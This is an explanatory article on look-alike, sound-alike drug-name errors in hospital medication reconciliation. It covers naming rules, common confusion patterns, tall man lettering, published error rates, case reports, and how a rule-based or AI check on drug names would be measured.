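# AI Checks for Drug-Name Confusion in Medication Reconciliation

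## What medication reconciliation is and how a similar name gets into the list

Medication reconciliation means finding out which medicines a patient actually takes, comparing them with the medicines ordered for that patient, and resolving the differences. Hospitals do it at admission, transfer between wards and discharge, when one group of staff hands the patient's treatment over to another. Errors include forgetting a drug, recording the wrong dose, and replacing a drug on the list with another that has a similar name. Software can check for these name swaps using fixed rules or AI.

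Pennsylvania's patient-safety agency collects reports of these failures, and *Breakdowns in the Medication Reconciliation Process* (Gao and Gaunt, 2013) describes one of them. A patient came into hospital with a home list that included the misspelled entry "tiazepam 15 mg". The admitting nurse entered diazepam, the sedative sold as Valium. The pharmacy processed the order as diazepam, and staff gave the morning medicines. The patient was unsure whether she took Valium, so the nurse checked the home list again and confirmed that she did. The patient actually took temazepam, a sleeping pill. The nurse's reading was natural because "tiazepam" is one letter away from diazepam and two away from temazepam.

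### The three tasks

Reconciliation starts with a best possible medication history. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Medication Reconciliation Implementation Guide* describes this as more thorough than the quick history usually taken on arrival. Someone interviews the patient or family where possible, then checks their account against other sources, such as pill bottles, the community pharmacy, the family doctor, a government database and earlier hospital records. The history covers prescribed, over-the-counter, herbal and recreational drugs, with the dose, frequency and route of each. It records what the patient actually takes, even if that differs from the prescription.

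Next, someone compares this history with the hospital's orders to find every difference. Finally, that person asks the prescriber about anything unexplained, and the prescriber either writes down the reason or corrects the order. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, divides the same work into five steps. *Effectiveness of digital platform in reducing unintentional medication discrepancies* (Phang, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) lists them. The main addition is a separate step for telling the patient and the next clinicians about the new list.

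WHO recommends that pharmacy staff do this work wherever possible, and that a trained doctor, nurse or other clinician do it where there are too few pharmacy staff. To get around the shortage, Dutch hospitals trained pharmacy technicians to take the histories, and pharmacy students have prepared them at Lille University Medical Center in France, the setting of *Effect of Pharmacy Student Peer Supervision* (2026). The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require each hospital to name a "qualified individual" of its choice to make the comparison. The goals also accept a good-faith effort at the history, because patients often cannot give complete information.

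Ideally all this happens within 24 hours of the decision to admit. WHO describes two arrangements. In the proactive one, staff complete the history first and the prescriber writes the orders from it. In the retroactive one, the prescriber writes orders straight away and somebody compares them with a full history afterwards. The proactive arrangement is probably better for catching forgotten drugs, but it can miss name confusion. If a wrong name gets into the history, the prescriber copies it into the orders, so the two lists agree and the comparison turns up nothing. The retroactive arrangement at least produces two lists with partly separate origins, though the patient may take the wrong drug before anyone compares them.

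### Differences on purpose and by accident

A discrepancy is any difference between two medication lists, and many are deliberate. A patient with pneumonia may get an antibiotic that was not on the home list, or a surgeon may leave out a blood-pressure drug to keep the patient's pressure from falling too far during an operation. If the surgeon notes the reason, WHO classes the discrepancy as intentional, and if not, as undocumented intentional. An undocumented intentional discrepancy is a record-keeping failure, not a medication error, but the two look identical in the record, and only the prescriber can confirm which it is.

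Hospitals also create deliberate differences by swapping a patient's usual drug for a related one. One patient in Gao and Gaunt's collection took Altace (a brand name; the generic name is ramipril) at home, and the hospital pharmacy substituted lisinopril. At discharge, someone recorded Altace as stopped and lisinopril as new. The patient went home with a lisinopril prescription but still had Altace there, and so ended up with two drugs for the same purpose.

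Reconciliation exists to catch unintended discrepancies. WHO sorts these into omissions, such as a daily aspirin that nobody ordered, and commissions, such as a blood-pressure pill that the family doctor had stopped two months earlier but that was still in the patient's bag. A dose changed by mistake from 0.025 to 0.25 mg also counts as a commission. WHO has no separate category for one drug replacing another, so a name swap appears as two entries, an omission and a commission, and a reader who takes the lines one at a time may not connect them. If amlodipine (for blood pressure) is missing and amiodarone (for heart rhythm) has been added, each change on its own could be a reasonable decision about a sick patient.

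### The path of a drug name through the hospital

The hospital usually gets a drug's name from the patient or a relative, and someone can misremember, misspell or mishear it. In another of the Pennsylvania cases, the family reported atenolol 150 mg. The hospital pharmacy thought the dose was too high, and a check with the patient's outside pharmacy showed that the drug was Avapro 150 mg, a brand of irbesartan.

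The outside pharmacy's record corrected that mistake, but such a record lists what the pharmacy dispensed, so it preserves any earlier mix-up. *Lookalike Drug Names Lead to Decades of Confusion*, in Pharmacy Times, describes a man with poison ivy who was prescribed hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The pharmacy gave him hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and he took it for a week, until his wife noticed that the tablets in the next bottle looked different. If he had entered hospital that week, the bottle and the pharmacy label would both have shown hydralazine. *Focus on Error Prevention* (Stewart, 2020) describes how the same two drugs can be confused at a pharmacy computer. An assistant with a printed prescription for hydroxyzine typed "apo-hydr", and the system listed hydralazine first.

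The name can also change when hospital staff copy it into a clinical note or reconciliation form. In one of the Pennsylvania reports, a nurse copied amlodipine from the patient's list as amiodarone. The patient's doctor noticed the mistake and discussed it with the nurse, who then thought the doctor had crossed out the entry, but the doctor had not. Staff also copy from earlier notes, which can repeat an old error. One discharge summary listed a patient's insulin dose as 60 units instead of 6, and when the patient returned a month later, the admitting staff copied the 60 and ordered it. A wrong drug name could be carried over in the same way.

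Then the prescriber turns the list into orders on a screen, typing a few letters and picking from a menu. Names that sound alike tend to sit close together on these menus, often with similar strengths and frequencies (Wollitz and O'Connor, 2015, *Medication Mix-Up*). Naunton, Gardiner and Kyle describe a patient who needed Slow-K, a potassium supplement, but the prescriber picked Slow-Na, a sodium supplement, from a drop-down list by mistake. A pharmacist reviewing the patient's home medicines caught the error before the first dose. Shortcuts carry the same risk. A user may type MET 500 for metronidazole, an antibiotic, in a system where that code stands for metformin, a diabetes drug. When a doctor gives the order aloud, the listener can mishear it.

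Hospital pharmacy staff check the order and take the product from a shelf, where they can pick up the one next to it by mistake. In the main case in Wollitz and O'Connor's article, a man came in with a blood pressure of 218/126, and his doctors correctly ordered minoxidil, which lowers it. The pharmacy sent up midodrine, which raises it. Both names begin with "mi" and both drugs come in 2.5 mg tablets. The nurse compared the delivery with the order and caught the error.

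A nurse can still take the wrong drug from a dispensing cabinet, so many hospitals scan the package's barcode at the bedside to check that it matches the order. A scan would probably have caught the midodrine error, but it could not have caught the diazepam error, because the order itself was wrong and the package matched it.

Staff and machines can compare a product with a correct order, but if the name changes before the order is written, every later check uses the wrong name. One Pennsylvania patient should have had isosorbide mononitrate, but a nurse wrote down isosorbide dinitrate. A doctor reconciled the entry and a pharmacist verified it, presumably because each was working from the previous entry. A night-shift pharmacist questioned it after one wrong dose. To catch this sort of error, someone needs evidence other than the recorded name: a second source, a dose that does not fit the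 drug, or a patient who has no condition that the drug treats.

### Wrong-drug errors and name-confusion errors

A wrong-drug error occurs when a patient is prescribed, dispensed or given a drug other than the one intended, for whatever reason. Ro and Jones (2025), in *Wrong Drug Events Across Pennsylvania Healthcare Facilities*, use a narrower definition, counting only events that reached the patient and in which the two drugs had different active ingredients. The broader definition suits a discussion of checks better, because a successful check stops the drug before it reaches the patient.

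Name-confusion errors are wrong-drug errors that happen because two drug names look or sound alike. Many wrong-drug errors have other causes. Gao and Gaunt describe a son who handed over one list with both his parents' medicines on it, and a care home that sent another resident's list along with the patient's own. In both cases the patient received someone else's drugs, and a tool that compares spellings would not have helped because every name was spelt correctly.

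The common label "look-alike, sound-alike" also covers more than name confusion. WHO's *Medication safety for look-alike, sound-alike medicines* includes products that resemble each other in packaging, shape or colour. According to *The problem of look-alike, sound-alike name errors* (2020), two similar names become more dangerous when the drugs also share a strength, a route or a use. Deciding whether a name caused a particular error usually takes some guesswork. The reports that Gao and Gaunt read did not mention similar names as a cause, so the analysts inferred it, partly from pairs with a long record of mix-ups.

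### Measuring a check

Any check on drug names sometimes misses a wrong drug and sometimes flags a correct order, and the usual measures describe how often it does each. In an invented example, a hospital checks 1,000 orders, 5 of which name the wrong drug. The check flags 4 of those 5, and also 50 of the 995 correct orders.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | An alarm on a correct order | 50 |
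| Missed error | A wrong order without an alarm | 1 |
| Sensitivity | Share of wrong orders that set off an alarm | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Specificity | Share of correct orders that set off no alarm | 945 of 995, or about 95% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that point to a real error | 4 of 54, or about 7% |

A check with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would give a pharmacist thirteen or fourteen alarms to work through for each real error it caught, because wrong orders are so rare that even a small share of the correct ones outnumbers them. If 50 of the 1,000 orders were wrong and the check had the same sensitivity and specificity, a little under half of its alarms would be real. A positive predictive value from one hospital therefore does not apply to another where errors are more or less common. Sensitivity is hard to measure because someone has to find the errors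 the check missed, without alarms to show where they are.

A rule-based check applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as displaying a warning if metformin is ordered for a patient whose problem list shows no diabetes. Anyone can read the rule and see why the warning appeared, but the rule covers only the cases its writers thought of. A machine-learning model is made by a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until they fit a set of examples. If the examples are several years of past orders, the model can then estimate how unusual a new order is. A language model is a machine-learning model trained on very large amounts of text, which lets it read and write ordinary language. Given a note that a patient calls "tiazepam" her sleeping pill, it could connect the description with temazepam, which no comparison of spellings would do. But it can also write a fluent sentence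 that names the wrong drug.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Wollitz and O'Connor suggest an everyday example in which a nurse wonders about an odd choice of drug, scans the barcode, and is reassured when it matches the order, even though the order is wrong.

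## How drugs are named and which names collide

Most prescription drugs have two names. The generic name belongs to the active ingredient, and any company may use it, while the brand name belongs to one company's product. Diovan, for example, is a brand name for valsartan, a drug for high blood pressure. Both names can appear in one patient's records, with the brand name on the box and the generic name on the pharmacy printout. The committees that choose generic names give related drugs similar names to show the relationship. Regulators who review brand names try to keep each one distinct from all other brand and generic names.

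### Generic names and their stems

WHO has published international generic names, which it calls International Nonproprietary Names (INN), since 1953. Its *Guidance on INN* describes how a drug gets one. The manufacturer applies with suggested names, and WHO staff compare these with existing generic names and trademarks. Once a panel of experts agrees on a name, WHO publishes it and allows four months for objections. If nobody objects, the name becomes final and normally stays with the substance permanently.

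The United States has its own naming body, the United States Adopted Names (USAN) Council, whose office the American Medical Association (AMA) runs. According to AMA's *Procedure for USAN name selection*, the council has five members, one each from the AMA, the American Pharmacists Association, the standards body United States Pharmacopeia and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), plus a member at large. The company, the council and WHO's experts must agree on a single name, and the council rejects any that is too similar to an existing generic or brand name. National names now nearly always match WHO's, but a few older ones differ, such as acetaminophen, the US name for paracetamol.

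A modern generic name has a prefix, sometimes a middle part, and a stem. The AMA's *United States Adopted Names naming guidelines* give the example of sildenafil, vardenafil and tadalafil, sold as Viagra, Levitra and Cialis. The stem -afil marks all three as drugs that block the same enzyme. The middle part -den- shows that the first two have similar chemical structures. The prefixes sil-, var- and tadal- have no meaning and serve only to tell the drugs apart.

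Stems save health workers from learning thousands of unrelated words. A nurse who knows valsartan can guess what an unfamiliar drug ending in -sartan does. But all drugs in a class then share several letters, and only a short, meaningless prefix separates them. The council says the prefix may not hint at the drug's use, a part of the body or the company, and should avoid the letters h, j, k and w, mainly so that the name works in other languages. New names also should not begin with x, z, "me" or "str". Each rule is sensible, but together they leave fewer ways to make two related drugs look different.

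The names of nearly all antibody drugs used to end in -mab. *What are the updated recommendations for naming monoclonal antibodies?*, by pharmacists at the University of Illinois Chicago, describes a growing risk of look-alike names in a category that had reached more than 800. The naming bodies changed the scheme in 2021. New antibodies now get one of several endings, such as -tug or -bart, depending on their structure, but older ones keep -mab.

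Bryan, Aronson and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature*, measured how similar shared stems make drug names. They collected all 7,987 international generic names published up to August 2012 and compared a random 1% of the single-word names (71) with the full set of 7,111. They used edit distance, the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other. Mercaptopurine, for leukaemia, and mercaptamine, for a rare kidney disease of children, have an edit distance of four. In one case they cite, a family doctor prescribed mercaptopurine for an infant who needed mercaptamine. After a month the child had low counts of every type of blood cell, but later recovered fully.

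Of 504,881 comparisons, 1,463 came out at a distance of four or less, about three in every thousand. A third of these close pairs shared a stem, and the closer the names, the larger the share:

| Edit distance | Pairs | Share with a common stem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 19 | 84% |
| 3 | 240 | 63% |
| 4 | 1,202 | 26% |

Fifteen of the 71 sampled names were within two letters of some other name. From this, Bryan and colleagues estimate that about 1,500 names in the full set have such a close match, though the sample is so small that the true number could easily be 900 or 2,300. They also examined 43 names that used their stems correctly and found problems in 20, such as a stem with two spellings or two unrelated stems that look alike. For instance, the stem -fenin marks a diagnostic aid and -fenine marks a painkiller.

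The study is good evidence that stems produce similar names, but weaker evidence of danger to patients, because Bryan and colleagues counted similar names rather than mistakes. Many generic names also belong to substances that never reach the market, and two similar names can only cause trouble if a hospital uses at least one of them. Bryan and colleagues suspect that most clinicians pay little attention to stems and recognise drug names as whole words. If so, stems make names more similar without helping clinicians much.

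### Brand names

A company chooses its drug's brand name, but in the United States the FDA must accept the name before the drug goes on sale. The agency explains how it decides in *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020), which is still its final guidance. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA judges each name case by case.

The FDA asks companies not to put a stem in a brand name in the position it would have in a generic name. A brand name ending in -sartan could suggest the wrong class of drug, and even if the class were right, it would add another similar name to a class that already has many. The agency accepts two-letter stems, which few people recognise, and stems that are part of ordinary English words, such as the "gest" in "congestion".

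Many brand names include a modifier, such as XR for a tablet that releases its drug slowly or ODT for one that dissolves in the mouth. Some modifiers have no standard meaning, and prescribers leave them out or pharmacists overlook them, so patients get the wrong formulation, strength or frequency. A reader can also mistake a "3" at the end of a name for three tablets or three days of treatment.

The FDA also advises against what it calls brand name extension, in which a company puts a familiar brand name on a product that contains none of the original's active ingredients. People who know the original assume that the new product contains the same drug or treats the same condition. Discontinued brand names cause a similar problem, because prescribers often still use them for the generic version and reference works still list them. A company that wants to reuse such a name has to show that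 people no longer connect it with the old drug.

The FDA screens each proposed name with software that compares it with marketed names and with confidential ones still under review. When two names are moderately similar, reviewers check whether they share a first letter and a run of at least three letters, a combination the agency considers a major cause of confusion. They also check whether the two drugs come in similar strengths or doses, since a prescription usually gives the strength right beside the name.

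The FDA also tests proposed names on its own health professionals, using simulated prescriptions, and encourages companies to run larger tests. A good simulation includes handwritten, spoken and typed orders, varied accents, background noise and drop-down menus. Even a large simulation will miss many problems. The FDA calculates that distinguishing an error rate of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 1,000 would take a sample of about 26,000, which it accepts is unrealistic. A mistake in a small test is therefore a serious warning, but the absence of mistakes is only weak evidence that a name is safe, and some confusing names will pass.

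The European Medicines Agency's Name Review Group vets brand names for medicines that the European Union authorises centrally. Individual countries approve other medicines, and the same product may have different brand names in neighbouring countries.

### Seven patterns of confusion

Names still collide where these rules allow it or where there is a gap between two sets of rules. The first six examples below are on the list of confused drug names from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit (ISMP, 2024). The seventh is in the FDA's guidance.

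1. Same opening letters: hydralazine and hydroxyzine, the pair that the pharmacy mixed up for the man with poison ivy. Both come in 10, 25 and 50 mg tablets.
2. Same stem: nicardipine and nifedipine. The ending -dipine marks drugs that relax blood vessels by blocking calcium. Since the two have overlapping uses, the wrong one may look quite reasonable for the patient.
3. Brand of one drug against generic name of another: Klonopin and clonidine. Klonopin is clonazepam, for seizures and panic attacks, and clonidine lowers blood pressure.
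4. Lost or misread modifier: Effexor and Effexor XR. Both contain the antidepressant venlafaxine but release it at different speeds, so the patient gets the right drug in the wrong form.
5. One brand name covering different ingredients: Dulcolax, which can be bisacodyl, a laxative that stimulates the bowel, or docusate sodium, which softens the stool.
6. Names alike mainly when spoken: cetirizine, an antihistamine, and sertraline, an antidepressant. They start with the same sound but different letters, and they are five letters apart by edit distance.
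7. One brand name meaning different drugs in different countries: Dilacor, which has been a brand of diltiazem in one country and digoxin in another. Both are heart drugs, but they are not interchangeable, and at least one patient who needed diltiazem took digoxin.

A pair can fit more than one pattern. Clonazepam and clonidine, the generic names behind pattern 3, are also paired on the ISMP list, as an example of pattern 1. In a misleading variant of pattern 2, unrelated drugs have names with the same ending. The antipsychotic aripiprazole has an ending that suggests it is related to omeprazole and rabeprazole, which reduce stomach acid. ISMP pairs it with rabeprazole and with acid-reducing drugs of that type in general. The list also pairs nystatin, which treats fungal infections, with the statins, which lower cholesterol.

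Pattern 5 is most common among products sold without a prescription, which the FDA's 2020 guidance does not cover. Dramamine, for travel sickness, can contain dimenhydrinate, meclizine or ginger root. These products matter in reconciliation because a patient may mention only the brand. In patterns 5 and 7 the two names can be identical, so comparing spellings cannot distinguish the products. Someone has to identify the ingredient from the package, the strength or the country of purchase.

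### Renaming a drug already on sale

If regulators approve a confusing name, the company can still change it. In the United States, the antidepressant vortioxetine first went on sale as Brintellix. Prescribers and pharmacists confused it with Brilinta, a brand of ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots in people with heart disease. A patient given the wrong drug could lose protection against a heart attack, or needlessly take a drug that promotes bleeding. The FDA warned about the mix-ups in July 2015, and in May 2016 it approved a new name, Trintellix.

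Changing the first letter moved the drug to another part of every alphabetical menu. But the European name is still Brintellix, so a traveller's medication list may show the old name. The ISMP list has also since paired Brilinta with another drug, the epilepsy treatment Briviact. The maker of Kapidex, a drug for acid reflux, renamed it Dexilant in 2010 after confusion with Casodex, for prostate cancer, and Kadian, a brand of morphine. The list now pairs Dexilant with the antidepressant duloxetine. Renaming a drug removes a known problem, but nobody can be sure which names the new one will be confused with until people start using it.

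Generic names are harder to change because every manufacturer uses them. The USAN Council will consider a change if a safety-monitoring system officially reports medication errors, but it keeps the old name unless it finds compelling reasons to replace it.

### The ISMP list

ISMP began publishing its list of confused drug names in 2008, according to MDedge's *Drug name confusion*. Its staff take pairs from official lists of look-alike names and from the organisation's newsletters, which draw on error reports that ISMP analyses. A 2023 revision added more than 80 pairs, and the current edition runs through June 2024. Of 82 additions that a pharmacist reviewed for MDedge, 20 involved cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics that includes cefazolin and cefotetan. These drugs have been in use since the 1980s, so a pair can cause confusion for decades before ISMP lists it.

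Hospitals can use the list to decide which drugs need extra safeguards. ISMP suggests putting both the brand and generic names on prescriptions, stating what the drug is for, and requiring users to type at least five letters before a computer displays matches. Five letters distinguish hydralazine from hydroxyzine, but not hydroxyzine from hydromorphone, a strong opioid, or hydrochlorothiazide, a blood-pressure drug, because the last three all begin with "hydro".

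The list has no error counts, so a pair that someone reported once looks the same as a pair that pharmacies confuse every week. There is also no record of how often people handle either drug safely. A pair missing from the list is not necessarily safe. The list includes hydralazine with hydroxyzine and metformin with metronidazole, but it omits several other real mix-ups, including diazepam with temazepam, amlodipine with amiodarone, and minoxidil with midodrine. A program that raised an alarm only for listed pairs would have missed all three.

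Some listed pairs, however, have names that hardly resemble each other. Influenza vaccine appears with the tuberculin used in tuberculosis skin tests, presumably because of how the products are packaged or stored. Name-similarity software will probably miss such pairs, and those misses should not count against it when the list is used as a test.

### Tall man lettering

Tall man lettering capitalizes the part where two names differ, as in niCARdipine and NIFEdipine. The FDA and ISMP publish recommended capitalizations, which hospitals use on screens, shelves and labels. The idea is that people read familiar words by their general shape and may not look at the letters that differ, so capitals break up the shape and draw the eye to those letters.

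Results for tall man lettering are fairly encouraging in the laboratory but less so in hospitals. In experiments published in 2004, Filik and colleagues asked people to look for a drug among pictures of packages. Participants made fewer mistakes when similar names had tall man letters. Later experiments by the same group suggested that the capitals help mainly when readers know what they are for. In *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors* (2016), Zhong and colleagues searched nine years of records from 42 American children's hospitals for likely mix-ups and found no clear fall after the lettering came into wide use.

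Both findings can be true. People in the laboratory were looking at the names and trying to tell them apart, whereas a busy prescriber may click on the first match or may have misheard the name. Mix-ups are also rare enough that a small benefit could go undetected in the hospital data. The lettering probably helps a little when someone chooses between two printed names, but there is little reason to expect more from it.

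Tall man lettering also becomes less useful as more names use it. Hydralazine is paired with at least three other names on the ISMP list, and one set of capitals cannot distinguish it equally well from all of them. If most names in a menu have tall man capitals, none of them stands out. Brand names normally start with a capital and generic names do not, but ISMP warns that tall man letters at the start of some brand names can make them hard to recognise as brands.

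Tall man lettering has a more basic limit in reconciliation, because spoken drug names carry no capitals and the lists patients bring from home rarely include them. If a nurse reads "tiazepam" on such a list and enters diazepam when the patient takes a different drug, the screen will show the wrong drug, written as diazePAM.

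## How often names are confused, and where in care it happens

Researchers who check hospital orders or doses one at a time find the wrong drug in one to about twenty of every thousand. Lambert collected the counts below in *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems*, a report to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

| Setting | Wrong drugs found | Per 1,000 |
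|---|---|---|
| UK hospital, pharmacists' review of inpatient orders | 39 of 33,012 orders | 1.2 |
| Orders that set off an alert in earlier work by Lambert's group | 176 of 127,458 orders | 1.4 |
| Emergency department | 11 of 3,136 orders | 3.5 |
| Hospital dispensing, direct observation | 554 of 140,755 doses | 3.9 |
| Saudi hospital, chart review | 10 of 1,582 orders | 6.3 |
| Prescriptions for children | 41 of 2,380 prescriptions | 17 |
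| Intensive care, direct observation | 12 of 645 doses | 19 |
| Kidney ward in Iran | 17 of 818 orders | 21 |

The rate on the Iranian ward is about seventeen times the UK rate, too large a gap to be due to chance. The three highest rates come from fairly small studies of children or very sick patients, whose treatment is complicated. Reviewers may also differ in what they call a wrong drug. A reviewer who includes poor choices of treatment will find more errors than one who counts only slips. The rates from the four largest counts are much closer together, between one and four per thousand.

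An Australian study in the same review found 2 wrong-drug errors per 100 admissions with one electronic ordering system and 8.5 with another. If each admission involves 20 drug orders, as Lambert assumes, those rates are about one and four errors per thousand orders. The choice of software may therefore affect the error rate a good deal, though the hospitals probably differed in other ways too.

All these counts include wrong-drug errors from any cause. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry* describes name confusion as probably the most common cause, but its introduction doesn't give the share of errors it accounts for. Records from Kyushu University Hospital in Japan give some idea of that share. Over seven years, staff picked the wrong drug 704 times while filling 664,887 inpatient prescriptions, or about once per thousand. Tsuji, Irisa and colleagues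 (2015), in *Relationship between incident types and impact on patients in drug name errors*, sorted these errors by what the two drugs had in common. The names were alike in 287 cases (41%), but in most of those the drugs also had the same use or looked alike. The name was the only similarity in 74 cases (11%).

Another 242 errors involved drugs with the same use but no resemblance in name or appearance. The pharmacy shelves its stock by use, so these drugs were probably close together. Similar names therefore played a part in between a tenth and two-fifths of the errors, depending on how much is attributed to shared use. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two names can share a run of letters without that causing the error.

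Software can also count slips that prescribers catch themselves. In Lambert's study, the software looked for prescribers who started an order for one drug, abandoned it, and within ten minutes ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient. If nobody ordered the first drug for that patient within 24 hours, the software counted an error. Before the hospitals turned on the alerts being tested, it counted about 2.8 errors per thousand orders for the study drugs in patients with no matching condition on the problem list.

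This method can cover millions of orders, but it can mistake a change of mind for an error, and it misses any error that nobody notices. It also leaves out orders written during medication reconciliation, because these caused many false positives in earlier work. A prescriber reviewing a patient's home medication list may have good reason to drop one drug and order a similar one, such as the hospital's usual substitute.

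### Why published shares run from 1% to 25%

Many articles report name confusion as a share of all medication errors rather than as a rate per order. The shares range from about 1% to 25%, mostly because the studies use different denominators.

Very little evidence supports the one-in-four figure. *The problem of look-alike, sound-alike name errors* reports that articles repeating it cite a list of suggested pairs, a commentary with a single case, or studies that found lower shares. Many papers also cite a 1996 report from the United States Pharmacopeia (USP) as the source of a 22% share, but the reviewers could not obtain the report and do not know how many errors it covered.

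The original studies in that review found lower shares. Name confusion accounted for 6.2% of 597 incident reports from emergency departments treating children, 7% of 2,044 near misses, and 14.7% of 607 reports of vaccine errors. Vaccines are a special case because several have very similar abbreviations, such as DTaP and Tdap. Pharmacy Times' *Look-alike, Soundalike Drugs* (2026) still gives 6.2% to 14.7% as the share of all medication errors.

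An estimate at the low end comes from *Patterns of medication errors across therapeutic drug classes* (Wali, Alqurashi and colleagues, 2026), which analysed voluntary reports from a Saudi hospital. Staff gave look-alike or sound-alike drugs as the cause in 100 of 6,496 reports, or 1.5%. Two-thirds of the errors were about dosing, including unclear or missing doses. If staff report every unclear dose, name errors will be a small share of the reports even if they are common. Each report also listed only one cause, so someone who confused two names after an interruption may have recorded the interruption instead.

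Another figure near 1% comes from a misreading. A USP analysis found that 1.4% of name mix-ups might have harmed patients. Drug Topics' *USP study finds drug-name confusion causes drug errors* misreported this as at least 1.4% of medical errors resulting from similar names. *Prevention strategies to identify LASA errors* reports the harm figure correctly, but also says that name confusion affects 1% of prescriptions dispensed in the United States. That is ten times the usual estimate for wrong-drug errors from all causes, which is one per thousand prescriptions.

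The counts in the table of *The problem of look-alike, sound-alike name errors*, 395 of 1,420,091 prescriptions and 244 of 113,346, come to name-error rates of 0.028% and 0.22%. The paper gives the range as 0.00003% to 0.0022%, which is too small by a factor of about a thousand at the low end and a hundred at the high end. The 395 were computer alerts about possible errors, all from 22 pairs of names.

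Someone designing a check should therefore ignore the shares and use a rate per order from a setting like their own. For a general hospital, one to four wrong-drug orders per thousand is a reasonable starting point. At four per thousand, a check with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would raise about 16 false alarms for each error it caught, and at one per thousand, about 62. A check that detects only similar names would do worse, because many wrong orders have other causes.

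### Where the mistakes begin

The largest collection of name mix-ups dates from 2003 to 2006 and comes mainly from MEDMARX, a USP programme to which more than 670 American health care facilities voluntarily reported medication errors. According to *Too many look-alike, sound-alike drug names* (2008), the records covered more than 25,000 actual mix-ups, 65% of which began in dispensing. Pharmacy technicians made the first mistake in 38.5% of cases and pharmacists in 23.7%. All the drugs passed through a pharmacy, so its staff had the most opportunities to confuse them. Seven of the mistakes may have caused or contributed to a death.

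In those years most American hospitals wrote orders on paper, so a technician might have to guess at a doctor's handwriting, and few hospitals scanned barcodes at the bedside. Now the prescriber usually picks the drug from a menu and a scanner can catch a wrong package, so a larger share of the remaining errors probably begins with the order. In the Saudi reports, 65.5% of errors began in prescribing and 0.9% in dispensing. But those reports cover every kind of medication error, and 93.5% of the errors never reached the patient, so they may mostly reflect what pharmacists noticed while checking prescriptions.

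On a ward, the nurse is often the last person who can catch a wrong drug. *Differences in recognition of similar medication names between pharmacists and nurses* (Tsuji, Irisa and colleagues, 2015) compared how often the two professions missed such errors at Kyushu. When the right and wrong products had similar names, pharmacists missed 43 of 466 errors (9%), and nurses then missed 9 of those 43 (21%). When the names were not similar, nurses missed 6 of 68 (9%).

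Tsuji and colleagues conclude that similar names mislead nurses more easily than pharmacists. They may be right, but the comparison is unfair to the nurses, who saw only errors that a pharmacist had already missed. Pharmacists could also compare a code on each product with one on the prescription, and nurses on the ward could not. The numbers are small, and the similar-name group included some cases of the right drug in the wrong strength.

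A mistake can also begin when someone searches for a drug by name. In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, went to get Versed, a sedative, for a 75-year-old woman who was anxious about a scan. Versed is an old brand name, and the dispensing cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. The nurse typed "VE" and found no Versed among the patient's medicines. She then used an override to access other drugs in the cabinet, typed "VE" again, and took out vecuronium.

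Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. It comes as a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid, and the vial carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent. The nurse mixed the powder with fluid, injected it and left. The patient stopped breathing and died the next day. In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide.

Versed and vecuronium have an edit distance of seven, so a program that compared the full names would probably not have flagged them. They were confused because the nurse searched by only two letters. Checking the order would not have caught the error, because the order was correct. ISMP recommends requiring at least five letters, which would have kept vecuronium off the list of matches. A barcode scan would have revealed the wrong drug, but the imaging area had no barcode reader.

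### What goes wrong in reconciliation

Errors in medication lists are far more common than wrong-drug orders. Hermann, Amann and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended medication discrepancies across key stages of the in-hospital medication process*, followed patients through a Munich hospital. At admission, 92 of 197 patients (47%) had at least one unintended discrepancy. Of the 206 discrepancies, 120 were omissions, 32 dosing errors and 27 wrong strengths. The other 27 (13%) were of all remaining types, including any drug swaps.

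About half of the admission discrepancies remained in the discharge letters. *REAMINAS* (2026), a study of medication lists from an emergency department, also found that many discrepancies lasted until discharge. Family doctors may then copy them into the patient's long-term treatment.

In Munich, Hermann and colleagues found 45 discrepancies in 72 transfers to or from intensive care, against 4 in 92 transfers between general wards. Intensive care used a prescribing system that could not exchange data with the one on the general wards, so staff presumably had to enter the drugs again. When nurses sorted tablets into each patient's dispenser, they put in the wrong drug 10 times in 2,866, or about 3.5 per thousand.

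Omissions made up an even larger share of discrepancies at a hospital in Bosnia and Herzegovina. In Kovačević, Nedinić and colleagues (2025), *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation*, pharmacists recorded 334 medicines for 65 patients, while the admitting physicians had recorded 189. The physicians relied mainly on talking to patients and on anaesthetists' reports. The pharmacists also checked other medical records and the medicines patients had brought with them. Of 112 unintentional discrepancies, 102 were omissions, 5 wrong doses, 3 wrong intervals and 2 medicines with no known indication.

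The Bosnian study had no category for one drug replacing another, so a swap would have counted as an omission plus an added drug. The number of swaps therefore can't exceed the number of added drugs. Only two of the study's discrepancies, the medicines without an indication, could be added drugs. Unless the pharmacists left some added drugs uncounted, nearly all the omissions were forgotten medicines.

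Dutch incident reports do have a category for substitutions. Limmen, van Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026), in *Causes and types of voluntarily reported unintentional medication discrepancies in care transitions*, classified 978 discrepancies:

| Type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 354 | 36.2% |
| Wrong dose or frequency | 266 | 27.2% |
| Addition | 243 | 24.8% |
| Substitution | 62 | 6.3% |
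| Wrong duration | 27 | 2.8% |
| Wrong instructions | 26 | 2.7% |

The 62 substitutions include swaps for any reason, so name confusion probably caused only some of them. Some of the 243 additions could also be part of a swap that staff recorded as two errors. The reports are voluntary, and people may be more likely to report a strange drug on the list than a missing vitamin.

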